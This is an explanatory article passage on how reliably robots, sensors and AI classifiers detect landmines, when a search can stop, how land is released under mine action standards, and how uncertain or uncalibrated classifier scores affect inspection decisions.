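- Hand-held metal detectors and magnetometers found over 95% of items that contained iron, but under 10% of plastic ones.
- Ground-penetrating radar was the only method that could find buried plastic targets. On a cart it found 55.6% of them, and on a drone 18.2%.

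An officer who read only "over 95%" would badly misjudge the risk in a lane with plastic mines. The table's figure of 5% undetectable mines is therefore plausible, and the share could be much larger for a metal detector used alone.

The gap between the two radars may not come only from lifting the radar off the ground. According to the Demining Research Community's catalogue, the cart and the drone carried different models of radar and surveyed different sites.

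Photographs can reveal a mine only if it is visible, and even then the detection rate depends heavily on its size. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) laid 21 inert mines on the ground in Kansas in January and May. They flew a drone over them at heights of 5 to 30 metres with a colour camera and a heat camera. Their best software scored 86.8% on a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Detection accuracy was 61.9% for anti-tank mines and 19.2% for the much smaller anti-personnel mines. A convoy commander may care mainly about the anti-tank figure, but a driver who climbs down to change a tyre depends on the anti-personnel one. All the mines lay on the surface, where a heat camera can detect them more easily than under soil.

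#### The same software in another country

A change of place can reduce detection as much as a change of target. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of object-detection software on pictures of two types of small surface mine in Italy, then tested them all on other pictures from Italy and on pictures from the United States. The version with the best overall score in Italy found 84.7% of the mines in the Italian pictures and 39.7% of those in the American pictures. All 35 versions scored lower on the American pictures.

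The ranking also changed. RF-DETR-Large was the most accurate version in the American pictures, where it found 67.5% of the mines, but it had not been the most accurate in Italy. Anyone who chose a version by its Italian results would have picked one that was less accurate in the American pictures.

The American pictures also differed in slope, camera angle, distance, plant cover and the colour of the targets, so the move from Italy doesn't fully explain the drop. The rates are for single pictures. A moving camera gets several chances at each mine, but successive pictures share the same light and background, so a robot that misses a mine in one frame will often miss it in the next. Lekhak and colleagues cite a drop in an earlier detector too, whose accuracy fell from 99.3% on partly familiar data to 71.5% on data that its makers had withheld from it entirely.

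Errors in the labels used to score a detector can also distort its score. In the original version of these data, the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American pictures. When the team corrected the swap and rescored the same software output, the average score of one family of detectors rose from 10.5% to 38.2%. In this case, a low score led to a re-examination. If the labellers had overlooked some mines, the missing labels would make a detector look better than it is, and people might never suspect a mistake.

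#### A detection rate needs a false alarm rate beside it

Because a more sensitive setting also brings more false alarms, engineers usually plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. *Ground tracking for improved landmine detection in a GPR system* (2025) does this for radar on test lanes covering a total of 21,450 square metres, and compares methods at up to 0.02 false alarms per square metre. At the top of that range, a truck lane one kilometre long and four metres wide would mean 80 unnecessary stops.

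Summaries of such plots can look reassuring even when the system would be hard to use. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to find a small mine with a drone camera that records many narrow bands of light. The best method scored 0.989 out of 1, which means, roughly, that it ranks a random mine pixel above a random background pixel 98.9% of the time. But a drone image contains far more background pixels than mine pixels. If a method wrongly flags 1% of a million background pixels, it produces 10,000 false alarms. The team therefore calls for tests that focus on how many of the alarms are real.

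### How many trials does a detection rate need?

Suppose a manufacturer buries some targets, its robot finds them all, and the manufacturer advertises a detection rate of at least 90%. Whether the test supports that claim depends on the number of targets. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding n targets in a row is pⁿ. A robot with a true rate of 90% would find ten out of ten about 35% of the time, and a much worse robot would occasionally do the same.

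The usual demand is 95% confidence, which means that a robot at or below the claimed rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a perfect run. So n has to be large enough to bring pⁿ down to 0.05:

| Detection rate to be shown | Trials needed without a single miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.6% | 748 |

Allowing one miss raises the number of trials needed to show a 90% detection rate from 29 to 46. The tester has to set the number of trials and allowed misses beforehand, because burying more targets after each miss until the results look good would invalidate the test.

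The calculation treats each attempt as a Bernoulli trial, which has two possible outcomes, here found or missed, and the same chance of success each time. The results from Oklahoma suggest that this chance varies when the targets include both iron and plastic, although *Evaluating Landmine Detection Systems*, a working paper on the statistics of missed mines, states that mine detection satisfies the conditions for such a trial. The numbers in the table therefore apply to one kind of target in one kind of ground. To show 99% for ten types of mine in three soils, an army needs 299 trials with no misses for each of the 30 combinations, or 8,970 trials in all.

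Public test data fall far short of this. *MineInsight* (Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings from a ground robot that drove along three tracks, each about 15 metres long, past 15 types of inert mine and 20 harmless objects such as cans and bottles. This was a clear improvement, since five of the six earlier datasets in the paper's comparison contained only one type of mine and the sixth contained two. Even so, if a detector found one example of each of the 15 types, that would show only that its detection rate across such mines is above 82%. For any single type, one success in one attempt shows only that the rate is above 5%.

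Testing on many pictures doesn't remove this uncertainty. Gallagher and colleagues report 35,640 evaluations, but these came from running many combinations of software and settings on 114 test images of the same 21 mines. This repetition helps compare the settings, but it provides little evidence about whether the software would detect a different mine.

### Four ways to check the estimate

Adding a different sensor is the most effective way to reduce the risk that remains after repeated passes. De Cubber and colleagues pair metal detectors with ground-penetrating radar because metal detectors alone no longer suffice against plastic mines and improvised devices with little metal. In the earlier example, where the first sensor cannot detect 5% of mines, the lane still carries a 2.5% risk after two clear passes. A third pass with the same sensor lowers that to 2.1%, while a single pass with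 a radar that finds only 55.6% of whatever is left would lower it to 1.1%. Although the radar is much the weaker instrument on paper, no number of passes with the first sensor could reduce the risk that far.

This assumes that the radar's misses are independent of the metal detector's. Both sensors could miss the same object if they ride on one robot that strays from the lane at a bend, or if one program combines their signals and discards whatever it doesn't recognise. The 55.6% rate also comes from only one field in Oklahoma, and the radar adds its own false alarms.

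Planted test targets measure the detection rate in the actual ground, with the actual crew, on the day of the search. Somebody hides inert targets in the lane without telling the crew how many there are or where. If the crew finds 24 out of 30, the rate is around 80%, whatever rate the manufacturer advertises. Gryphon's makers faced the same kind of blind test in Croatia. Someone must recover every planted target afterwards. However careful the test, people can only plant the types of target they have thought of, so it can't measure how well the crew would find others.

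A second, independent team can estimate how many mines both searches missed if the first team marks its finds and leaves them in place. Suppose the first team finds 20 mines. The second team, without seeing the marks, finds 18, including 15 of those 20. It has found 75% of the first team's mines. If it found the same share of all the mines, its 18 finds are 75% of a total of 24. The teams have found 23 different mines between them, so they have missed about one.

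Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, and their method has the same weakness. If some mines are harder for both teams to find, the teams' finds overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also leaves out any type of mine that neither team's equipment can detect. Two analysts who review the same sonar recording judge it independently but share the same data, so their agreement is no evidence about mines that left no echo.

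Sampling means searching part of the cleared ground again. In humanitarian demining, outside inspectors also use it to decide whether to accept the work. It is unlikely to find a single remaining mine. If inspectors check a random tenth of a field with one mine left in it, they will miss the mine nine times out of ten, even with a perfect detector. Sampling is better at exposing a team whose work is bad throughout.

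The record of sampling cleared land is discouraging so far. In five countries in 2010, inspectors sampled 7.1 million square metres at a cost of 5.9 million US dollars and found about six mines, or roughly a million dollars per mine (GICHD, 2012). The same review cites research that found the added confidence "negligible", and notes that the international standard for this sampling derives from one for factory production. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* also concludes that the sampling plans are not always the best choice when costs are considered, and raises the concern that wide sampling takes resources away from land that is still uncleared.

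Finding six mines in 7.1 million square metres most likely means that the clearance was good. But the inspectors could also have found so few because they used the same type of detector as the deminers and missed the same types of mine. To tell which explanation is right, they would have to check at least some of the ground with a different method. They would learn more from each square metre they sampled, even if they covered less land.

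GICHD's *Post-clearance inspection* says that inspection does little to explain the quality of the work but gives deminers a valuable incentive to do it well, a benefit that the count of mines leaves out. The prospect of inspection won't make a robot drive more carefully, but it might make the people who calibrate its detector and plan its lanes more careful.

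## When has a search gone far enough?

If some mines are of a type the robot's sensor cannot detect, the truck lane still carries a 2.1% risk after any number of clear passes. The engineer officer therefore has to stop searching at some point, even though a mine may still be there. Commanders and deminers use three rules to decide when to stop, and a lane can satisfy one rule but not another. They stop when the drawbacks of another pass would outweigh its benefits, when the search has reached a required percentage of clearance, or when they have made all reasonable effort.

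### Stop when another pass costs more than it saves

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by finding something out before acting. Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the officer will open the lane whatever the robot reports, a second pass has no value, however good the sensor is. The value of an extra search is the expected loss from the best decision now minus the expected loss from the best decision after the search, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

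The officer's lane has had one clear pass, and the risk that it holds a mine is 5.9%. Suppose a mine strike is a loss of 100 units, counting the truck, the driver's injuries and the blocked lane, and each pass is a loss of 2 units. Suppose also that a truck will hit any mine left in the lane, and that engineers can destroy any mine the robot finds without further loss. The expected loss from opening the lane now is then 5.9 units.

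Out of 1,000 lanes in this position, about 20 hold a mine that the sensor cannot detect, and about 38 hold one that it missed by chance. A second pass should find nine-tenths of those 38, which lowers the chance of a strike by nearly 3.5 percentage points. The pass saves about 3.5 units and uses 2, so it is worth making. A third identical pass would save only about 0.4 units, because few detectable mines would remain.

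Now suppose the officer can borrow a different sensor, which finds half of the mines the first cannot detect and 90% of the others. Each step again costs 2 units, and the table shows what each step saves.

| Next step | Saving if a strike costs 100 | Saving if a strike costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Second pass, same sensor | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Third pass, same sensor | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Different sensor, as the third pass | 1.4 | 2.8 |
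| Different sensor, as the second pass | 4.5 | 8.9 |

If a strike counts as a loss of 100, the different sensor is the better choice for the second pass, but it isn't worth using after two passes with the first sensor. An officer who always finishes with one sensor before considering another would never find out that switching earlier is better.

The officer should also compare these steps with taking the other road. Making a second pass with the same sensor and then opening the lane adds up to 4.4 units, 2 for the pass and 2.4 for the remaining risk. If the fuel and delay of the detour come to 4 units, the detour is better. With the different sensor, the total for the lane falls to 3.4, and the lane is again the better choice.

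#### Whose losses?

The figure of 100 units depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a contractor pays for the passes and would lose only 50 units if a truck hit a mine, because the injury and the lost truck fall on others. A second pass is worth 1.7 units to the contractor, so the contractor stops after one. The army that owns the truck would make the second pass. If the army also counts harm to the villagers who will use the track after the war, the loss from a strike may well be 200 units or more, and the different sensor becomes worth using even for a third pass. Each calculation is correct for the losses it includes. The law may later require the contractor to compensate others for some of their losses, but this affects the decision to stop only if the contractor expects it.

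The rule also depends on estimates that the robot can't supply. If 10% of the mines are undetectable instead of 5%, using the different sensor for a third pass reduces the expected loss by 2.4 units, which makes it worthwhile even when a strike counts as a loss of 100. If the chance that the lane held a mine was 2% at the start instead of 30%, even the first pass reduces the expected loss by only 1.7 units, too little to justify searching at all under the rule. An officer unsure of these figures should try several and see whether the decision changes. In this example, a second pass is still worthwhile if the undetectable share doubles, but not if the starting chance is much lower.

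### Stop at a required percentage

If a required clearance percentage is set, the commander does not have to put a value on a driver's life. Naval planners commonly use such a percentage. In *Evaluation of mine threat*, a report from NATO's undersea research centre, Redmayne (1996) expresses "percentage clearance" as the probability that the operation removes a mine at a given position across a channel. A report of 90% clearance is therefore a calculation about the clearance effort, not a count showing that nine-tenths of the mines are gone.

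The captain of the first ship through needs a different number. Redmayne defines risk as the probability that a ship sets off a mine and suffers a stated level of damage, such as enough to make it abort its mission. In the simplest case, this is

threat to the first ship = 1 − (1 − D/C)ⁱ

where C is the width of the channel, i is the number of mines in it, and D is the damage width, roughly the width of the strip in which a passing ship would set off a mine and be damaged. Each mine has a chance of D/C of catching the ship. The ship has to get past all of them, so the formula multiplies its chances of escaping each one.

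In a channel 1,000 metres wide, a mine with a damage width of 50 metres has a 5% chance of damaging a passing ship. If the channel holds ten mines and the navy removes 90% of them, one remains and the threat is 5%. If it holds 100 mines, removing 90% leaves ten and the threat is 40%. The navy would have to remove 99 of the 100 to bring the threat down to 5%. Removing a fixed percentage is therefore adequate for a small minefield but not for a large one, and the commander may not know how large the minefield is.

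The simple formula assumes that mines lie at random across the channel and are all ready to fire. Redmayne relaxes both assumptions. Ships try to keep to the middle of a channel, so a mine near the centre line matters more than one at the edge, and two operations with the same average percentage can leave different risks. The width to be searched also depends on how accurately a ship steers, because the standard NATO channel width is the damage width plus six times the standard deviation of the ship's navigational error. With a damage width of 50 metres, a ship whose error has a standard deviation of 50 metres needs a channel of 350 metres. A ship with twice that error needs 650 metres, which nearly doubles the area to search.

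Some mines let a number of ships pass before they fire, so a safe first passage doesn't prove that the channel is safe for the rest of the convoy. Redmayne also calculates the threat to later ships and the expected casualties. The formulas agreed well with a computer simulation in the limited situations Redmayne tried. This is useful evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that planners will have the right figures to put into it.

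#### How many mines were there to begin with?

To turn a percentage into a risk, planners need some idea of how many mines the enemy laid. Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy research centre, describes in *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity* how staffs repeat a clearance until the calculated risk falls to a threshold. Rosenthal objects that some traditional methods start by assuming that every number of mines is equally likely. In practice, this gives about the same results as expecting a quadrillion mines, enough to place one roughly every 0.6 metres across the world's oceans.

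The starting assumption can change when the search stops. If every number of mines is equally likely at the start, a search that detects 90% of mines and finds none leaves a 10% chance that at least one remains. For the truck lane, with a 30% starting chance of one mine and no undetectable types, that chance was 4.1%. If the limit is 5%, a planner using the first assumption orders another pass and a planner using the second opens the lane, although both have the same sensor and the same report.

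Rosenthal proposes that staffs state whether they expect few or many mines and how sure they are. After the clearance, a statistical test would show whether the results differed greatly from that estimate. This seems better than expecting a quadrillion mines. But a staff that confidently expects few mines will stop early, and the test uses only what the search found. If the sonar can't detect the type of mine present, finding nothing will seem to confirm the staff's mistaken estimate.

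A deadline can also reverse the rule, so that the time available determines how much risk is acceptable. In *A new risk model for mine counter operations* (2020), Captain Scott Craig of the Royal Australian Navy recalls the 2003 clearance of the Khawr Abd Allah, the waterway leading to Iraq's ports. The work was estimated to take about four weeks, but the crews got 24 hours so that a British ship could deliver humanitarian supplies. Whatever risk remained after that had to count as acceptable. Sending the ship may have been right, since people ashore needed the supplies. But if the record showed only "acceptable risk", the next captain could not tell that the deadline had set the standard.

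### Stop after all reasonable effort

A family that receives a farm field had no part in deciding how much weight to give a mine strike, and can do little with a clearance percentage. Under the International Mine Action Standards, the test is instead whether the people who release the land have done enough to justify confidence in it. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009, amended 2019) sets out how they can meet that test.

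The first survey uses records and interviews to sort land by the kind of evidence found. Indirect evidence, such as good farmland that nobody uses or an accident whose exact location is unknown, makes land a "suspected hazardous area". Direct evidence, such as visible mine parts or an explosion during a grass fire, makes it a "confirmed hazardous area". Local fear doesn't count as evidence by itself, and surveyors shouldn't mark land as suspected merely because they couldn't reach it.

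Where doubt remains, teams next carry out a technical survey, using detectors, dogs or machines to look for physical evidence and narrow the boundaries. They then clear the ground to a specified depth. Teams normally work in this order but may skip a step. They may also go back to an earlier one, since a mine found during clearance can show that the boundary was wrong.

Teams may release land where they found no evidence of contamination if their efforts could reasonably have been expected to find such evidence if it existed. Where they did find contamination, their efforts must have been good enough to find and remove all of it within the specified limits. Both cases require the same confidence, so a family should be able to trust a field released after interviews as much as one that deminers searched by hand. UNMAS also says that authorities shouldn't release suspected land merely because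 it has little effect on the community, though they may leave it until later. This differs from the value-of-information rule, under which low stakes can be a good reason to stop searching.

#### How much evidence is enough?

Each country's mine action authority sets the thresholds. UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort* (2021), an advisory note, gives examples of what might justify releasing land:

- Farmers have cultivated it for three years to a depth of 10 centimetres, and two informants besides the landowner confirm this.
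- Builders have worked there for three months to a depth of one metre without an accident.
- A tiller has covered the whole area, and a second clearance method has covered it again.
- Deminers have systematically searched at least 25% of it by hand and found no direct evidence.

The first two thresholds depend on interviews with people who have already taken the risk. Three years of ploughing by tractor is in effect a long search of the ground, but it gives little evidence about anything deeper than the plough reaches. The third threshold combines two different methods, which works well provided they don't miss the same things.

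Like sampling after clearance, the 25% threshold is better at revealing widespread contamination than a single mine. A perfect search of a quarter of a field has about a 6% chance of missing all of ten randomly scattered mines, but a 75% chance of missing a single mine. The threshold is sensible because the purpose of technical survey is to find signs that someone mined the area, but a lone mine is as dangerous to a farmer as one of many.

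Buildings need other limits because a clearance depth is of little use in a stairwell. GICHD's guide bases the limits on the threat and on how people will use the building, and the standard it quotes requires teams to deal with structural surfaces and loose items. The clearance plan must also specify what happens when new evidence changes the threat assessment. If a robot finds an unexpected type of device on the third floor, the team may need to go back to the two floors it has already finished.

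#### Checking the effort

Quality assurance starts before the search, when the national authority accredits the organisation. During the work, the authority's monitors check that staff, equipment and procedures meet the agreed requirements. Quality control then checks the reports and the land. UNMAS doesn't always require a formal inspection after clearance, which fits the poor return from sampling in 2010, but it wants authorities to keep monitoring released land for accidents and missed items.

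The records should let someone else follow each decision. They include equipment tests, logs of key decisions and handover papers. A robot's records would presumably also need the path it actually took, its detector settings and its software version, because an investigator can't ask it later why it passed over an object.

The rule's weak point is the word "reasonable". An authority with little money and a long waiting list may be tempted to set too low a standard. Even an honest authority can only ask for methods that work against dangers it knows about. UNMAS lists several ways explosives can remain after good work: surveyors overlook women or children who know something, the equipment can't detect the item, or a landslide moves it. Stopping a search is justified partly because someone will come if a farmer later reports a find, so an authority with no lasting arrangement for this hasn't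 made all reasonable effort, however well its teams searched.

### Can AI choose where to survey first?

Survey costs much less than clearance, so looking in the right places saves a lot of money. Gray (2014), in *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series*, describes desk assessment as one of the cheaper stages of the process. In 2011 GICHD complained that too much land still went through full clearance when survey could have released it. Several groups now use machine learning in desk assessment to estimate which land is most likely to hold mines.

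The best-documented attempt, *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), studied 15 municipalities in Colombia's Antioquia region that the authorities had already declared free of mines. It divided the land into squares of 500 by 500 metres and marked each one where deminers had confirmed a hazard or found mines. Only 1.6% of the squares were marked. The choice of these municipalities matters because elsewhere a square may have no recorded mines only because nobody has searched it.

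The software predicts risk from past mine incidents, the terrain and signs of the armed conflict, such as the distance to coca crops or to power lines that guerrillas attacked. Neighbouring squares resemble each other, so a model can score well by copying the result from a nearby square. To prevent this, Dulce Rubio and colleagues kept whole areas out of training and tested the model on those. They report that it beat earlier methods in these simulated deployments. They also began a field pilot in two areas and describe the first feedback as positive, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many mines were found or missed.

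Even a correct warning leaves surveyors a 25-hectare square to examine. A low score doesn't justify releasing land, because it is based on the land's resemblance to other places and nobody has examined the land itself. *Desk-AId* (2024) describes another system, which produces risk maps for regions new to its model, and reports that these maps significantly shrink the hazardous area. A smaller area saves work only if the land outside it is free of mines.

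Ukraine has a much larger problem, with more than 133,000 square kilometres still potentially affected in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *At URC 2026, humanitarian demining was presented as a cornerstone for investment* (2026). In March 2024 the ministry had signed an agreement with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Economy Ministry signs agreement to use artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a planned platform that would combine survey results with the economic value of farmland, the distance to utilities, the condition of equipment and the availability of teams. Its recommendations would therefore reflect how useful and convenient a site is to clear as well as how dangerous it is.

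Few results have been published. A news item on a pilot in the Kharkiv region, despite its title, *SESU deminers cleared over 2,000 explosive ordnance items in Kherson region* (2024), credits the software with "significant accuracy" in finding high-risk areas but gives no figures. Censor.NET's *Humanitarian demining* reports that the defence ministry has since presented a separate platform for ranking farmland, for use in planning from 2026. It also says that Ukrainian forces surveyed over 490 square kilometres of farmland in 2025 and cleared 367 of them. That work came before the new planning method, so it can't count as a result of it.

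The demining charity HALO Trust uses AI to spot mines and other explosives in drone pictures. The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* puts the AI's accuracy at around 70%. That figure doesn't measure how well software ranks land, which is a different task. It also doesn't separate missed mines from false alarms, so it would be hard to use even for planning a drone search.

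To test a ranking properly, surveyors would have to visit some low-ranked land chosen at random. If they search only the land the software ranks highly, they'll find mines there but never learn of any mines it missed, and the next version will then be trained on their reports.

Ukraine's government prioritizes land whose return to use would bring the greatest economic benefit. This is a defensible way to use scarce teams, but it again raises the question of whose losses count. HALO began work near the village of Myrotske after a serviceman stepped on a mine while collecting firewood. Ranking land by economic benefit would probably put woodland like this well below a wheat field.

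### What waiting costs, and what going early costs

People may lose a great deal while they wait for a search to end, and some of them get hurt. More searching is therefore not always the cautious choice, though all three stopping rules can make it look that way.

During the Korean War, mines off Wonsan held a task force of 250 ships offshore for two weeks, with 50,000 marines and soldiers aboard, as Goodwin recounts in *An Introduction to Naval Mines and Mine Warfare*. Large areas are still slow to search, even with modern equipment. Naval Mine Warfare's *80 Sea Mines Could Take Months to Clear* considers a search of 64 square nautical miles by an underwater vehicle whose sonar covers a strip 80 metres wide. The vehicle would have to travel about 1,500 nautical miles, which would take nearly 16 days nonstop at four knots, not counting the time needed to review the recordings and inspect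 objects. The article's simplified estimate is that reaching sufficient confidence would take at least four to five weeks. For merchant shipping, that time also adds the costs of insurance and delayed cargo, which a navy may leave out of its own calculation.

Farmers lose harvests while their land stays closed. According to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, the government expected farmers to harvest 350,000 tonnes of wheat in one season from fields that deminers had returned, and 80% of the returned land was already in use. Waiting can also lead to injuries, because closing land doesn't keep everyone off it. The serviceman at Myrotske, for example, was hurt before the deminers arrived.

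Troops may also come under fire while they wait. Suppose the officer's convoy stands in the open during each pass, with a 2% chance of an attack that costs 100 units. The expected cost of a pass then rises from 2 units to 4. A second pass with the same sensor saves only 3.5 units, so it is no longer worth making, but one with the different sensor saves 4.5 and still is. Faster searching helps here because it shortens the exposure, even if it finds no more mines.

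Going early can kill people and destroy trucks, and a wreck can block the lane for everyone behind it. It can also destroy the searching machine. That loss isn't a pure waste, because a robot that drives over a mine has found it. But if it was the unit's only robot, the officer has also lost the means to search the next lane, which may be worth far more than the robot's price.

### Do expendable machines make commanders bolder?

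Pollitt describes how researchers compared about 450 systems and techniques for countering mines and obstacles. They weighed how thoroughly and how fast each one clears, and the risk to the forces that follow and to those doing the clearing. Critics could reasonably worry that once robots do the clearing, commanders will grow careless about the forces that follow and will enter dangerous places with little information, because the first loss would be only a machine.

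Having a robot might also lead a careful officer to expose people to more danger. Suppose no robot is available, the lane has a 30% chance of holding a mine, and a detour means a loss of 8 units. The expected loss in the lane is 30 units, so the officer takes the detour and the drivers avoid the lane's risk. With a robot, two clear passes reduce the chance of a mine to 2.5%, and opening the lane now has a smaller expected loss than the detour. The officer has acted sensibly and the convoy arrives sooner, but the drivers face a danger they would otherwise have avoided. Critics are right that cheap machines can bring people into dangerous places, even when the information is fairly good, as it is here.

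Using machines can also lead to better information. If soldiers searched the lane on foot and each pass carried a 2% chance of a casualty, counted as a loss of 100 units, the officer would stop after one pass. A robot lowers the expected loss enough to justify a second. How the officer uses this advantage depends on discipline and on pressure from superiors, since a commander who has 24 hours cannot wait for four weeks of robot passes.

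Some cases support the critics. The Straits Times describes a remotely controlled excavator at a demining site north of Kyiv that digs into ground littered with unexploded ordnance and grinds it up. Nobody examines each object first, and few people would want to do this work from a driver's cab. But the operator sits in a steel cage only a few metres away, so they are still in some danger. De Cubber and colleagues warn that wrong information from a robot can kill indirectly, and they treat the right level of trust in it as a key part of the design. Their warning shows that the robot's builders take misplaced trust seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

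In two other cases, there is no sign that the machine drew people in behind it. Russian forces used the Uran-6 only on ground they had already secured, and New York's fire commanders pulled their people out of the collapsed garage before sending in the robot. Both times, commanders sent the machine where they judged it suitable.

None of these cases shows what the same commander would have done without the machine. An experiment could come closer to showing this. Researchers could give officers identical reports on a lane, tell half that soldiers had collected the information at some risk and half that a robot had, and count how many more passes each group orders before sending the trucks.

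## What should a machine do when it meets something it cannot identify?

After two clear passes, most of the risk left in the truck lane came from mines that the robot's sensor could not detect. But a robot can also detect an object clearly and have no correct label for it. Suppose its camera picks up a grey box of a type missing from the training pictures. Ideally, the software would report that it doesn't recognise the box, but many programs might label it a tin can with 98% confidence.

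### Why software can be confident and wrong

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, here mine, tin can and stone. It calculates a raw score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

If the grey box scores 5 as a can, 1 as a mine and 0 as a stone, the formula gives "can" about 98%. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 would give the same result, because only the differences between the scores matter. The second set might mean that the box resembles nothing on the list, but the percentages don't show that.

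Keeping the raw scores helps only partly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a network only on known classes does not require it to learn what sets other things apart from them. Software that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar by measuring how far each picture's features, as the network represented them, lay from those of the training pictures. This common method scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network represented dogs much like cats.

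Military software has had the same weakness. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) notes that existing programs assumed every target would belong to a class from the training data. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on spotting aircraft in radar images, cites Dhamija's finding that most object detectors are overconfident when they mistake an unknown object for a known one.

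### Can software notice that an object is new?

Most methods for detecting unfamiliar objects look for an uncertain prediction or unusual features. Li and colleagues argue that neither is the same as being new. A familiar mine half covered by leaves may produce an uncertain prediction, while the grey box produces a confident one. The researchers examined larger networks, more data, groups of networks and an extra class for unseen objects, and concluded that none of these solves the problem.

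This is a strong argument against relying on a warning of unfamiliarity, but a weaker one against having it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) accepts that perfect detection is impossible when known and new objects can produce the same data, but adds that practical methods may still succeed because real data are often easier than the worst case. Some poor results may also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Correcting this raised a detection score from 0.326 to 0.911.

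A warning can be especially useful at sea, where the seabed holds many kinds of objects. *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification* (2017) describes a sonar program that flags objects foreign to its training set. A flag may save an operator from recovering an oddly shaped rock or alert them to a device with a new shape. But according to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a different sonar brand, operating frequency or environment can also make images differ from the training data. A sudden rise in flags may therefore result only from a change in the navy's equipment.

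### The 2025 study of landmines and unexploded ordnance

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a classifier's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout means switching off parts of a network at random. Engineers normally do this only during training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they also do it afterwards. The network classifies the same picture many times, each time with different parts switched off. The average of the results is the prediction, and their variance, or how widely they scatter, is the measure of uncertainty. If the result changes whenever a few parts are missing, it probably rests on weak evidence.

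The team retrained ResNet-50, an image network already trained on everyday pictures, to classify grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, using 5,208 images from a public simulated dataset. The network had one dropout layer with a rate of 10%, and the team ran each test picture through the network 100 times.

The classifier labeled all 248 clean test images correctly, though its uncertainty varied. The team then used two standard methods to alter a picture of a grenade so slightly that a person would not notice. They also looked at noisy pictures.

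| Picture | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered grenade | Correct | 0.222 |
| Same picture, first method, three strengths | Wrong each time | 0.278, 0.434, 0.555 |
| Same picture, second method, two strengths | Wrong both times | 2.454, 5.614 |
| A noisy picture | Correct | 0.839 |

Uncertainty rose with every alteration, as the team had hoped, but these figures would make it hard to set a threshold for referral. A threshold of 0.6 would catch both errors from the second method but miss all three from the first, and it would refer the noisy picture, which the network had classified correctly. An officer also can't read the figures as probabilities. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the study must have used some other scale.

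The test was also easier than a real search. The noisy pictures came from the training set, so they weren't new to the network. There was no class for harmless objects, so the study couldn't show whether the network would mistake a mine for a can. Most importantly, every picture belonged to one of the four known classes, so nobody tested the network on anything like the grey box. The team calls the work a proof of concept. In their 2026 benchmark, Lekhak and colleagues still describe its robustness in real conditions as unresolved.

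On the benchmark's American pictures, a program called D-FINE-XLarge was right in 97.8% of its detections but found only 36.1% of the mines. An uncertainty score for each detection would not help find the other 63.9%, because the program can't refer an object for review if it never detected it.

### When is an object worth inspecting?

Suppose the software does produce a usable probability p that an object is a threat. Let I be the cost of inspecting the object and M the cost of wrongly leaving it. The expected cost of leaving it is p × M. Inspection costs I whatever the object turns out to be, if we assume that it always settles the question. The robot should therefore refer the object when p × M is greater than I, which means when

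p > I / M

If missing a threat is 500 times as bad as making an inspection, the machine should request an inspection whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 0.2%. A program that chose the likelier label would call an object harmless at any probability below 50%, a threshold 250 times as high. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the threats they look at, an inspection prevents only that share of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to 0.25%.

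A low threshold creates a lot of work. Suppose a robot finds 10,000 objects along its routes. It gives 100 of them a 60% chance of being a threat, 1,900 a 1% chance, and 8,000 a 0.05% chance. If these probabilities are right, the groups contain about 60, 19 and 4 threats.

| Inspect an object if its probability is above | Inspections | Threats left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 23 | 11,600 |
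| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0% (inspect everything) | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The 0.2% threshold has the lowest cost, but it requires 20 times as many inspections as the 50% threshold. At ten minutes each, the inspections take 333 hours instead of 17. If people don't have those hours, each inspection costs more than 1 because it takes time from another, and the threshold should be higher. A tired operator may also judge the two-thousandth object less carefully than the first. Whoever sets the threshold may have to answer for it if the robot leaves a threat behind.

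#### What a badly calibrated score does

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if they match how often threats actually occur. Of the objects scored at 0.05%, one in 2,000 should be a threat. Suppose the true rate in the group of 8,000 is 0.5%. The group then contains 40 threats instead of 4, and leaving it costs 20,000 units, compared with 8,000 for inspecting it. The robot still leaves those objects because the rule uses the wrong probability, and the total cost rises to 22,000, more than twice the cost of inspecting everything.

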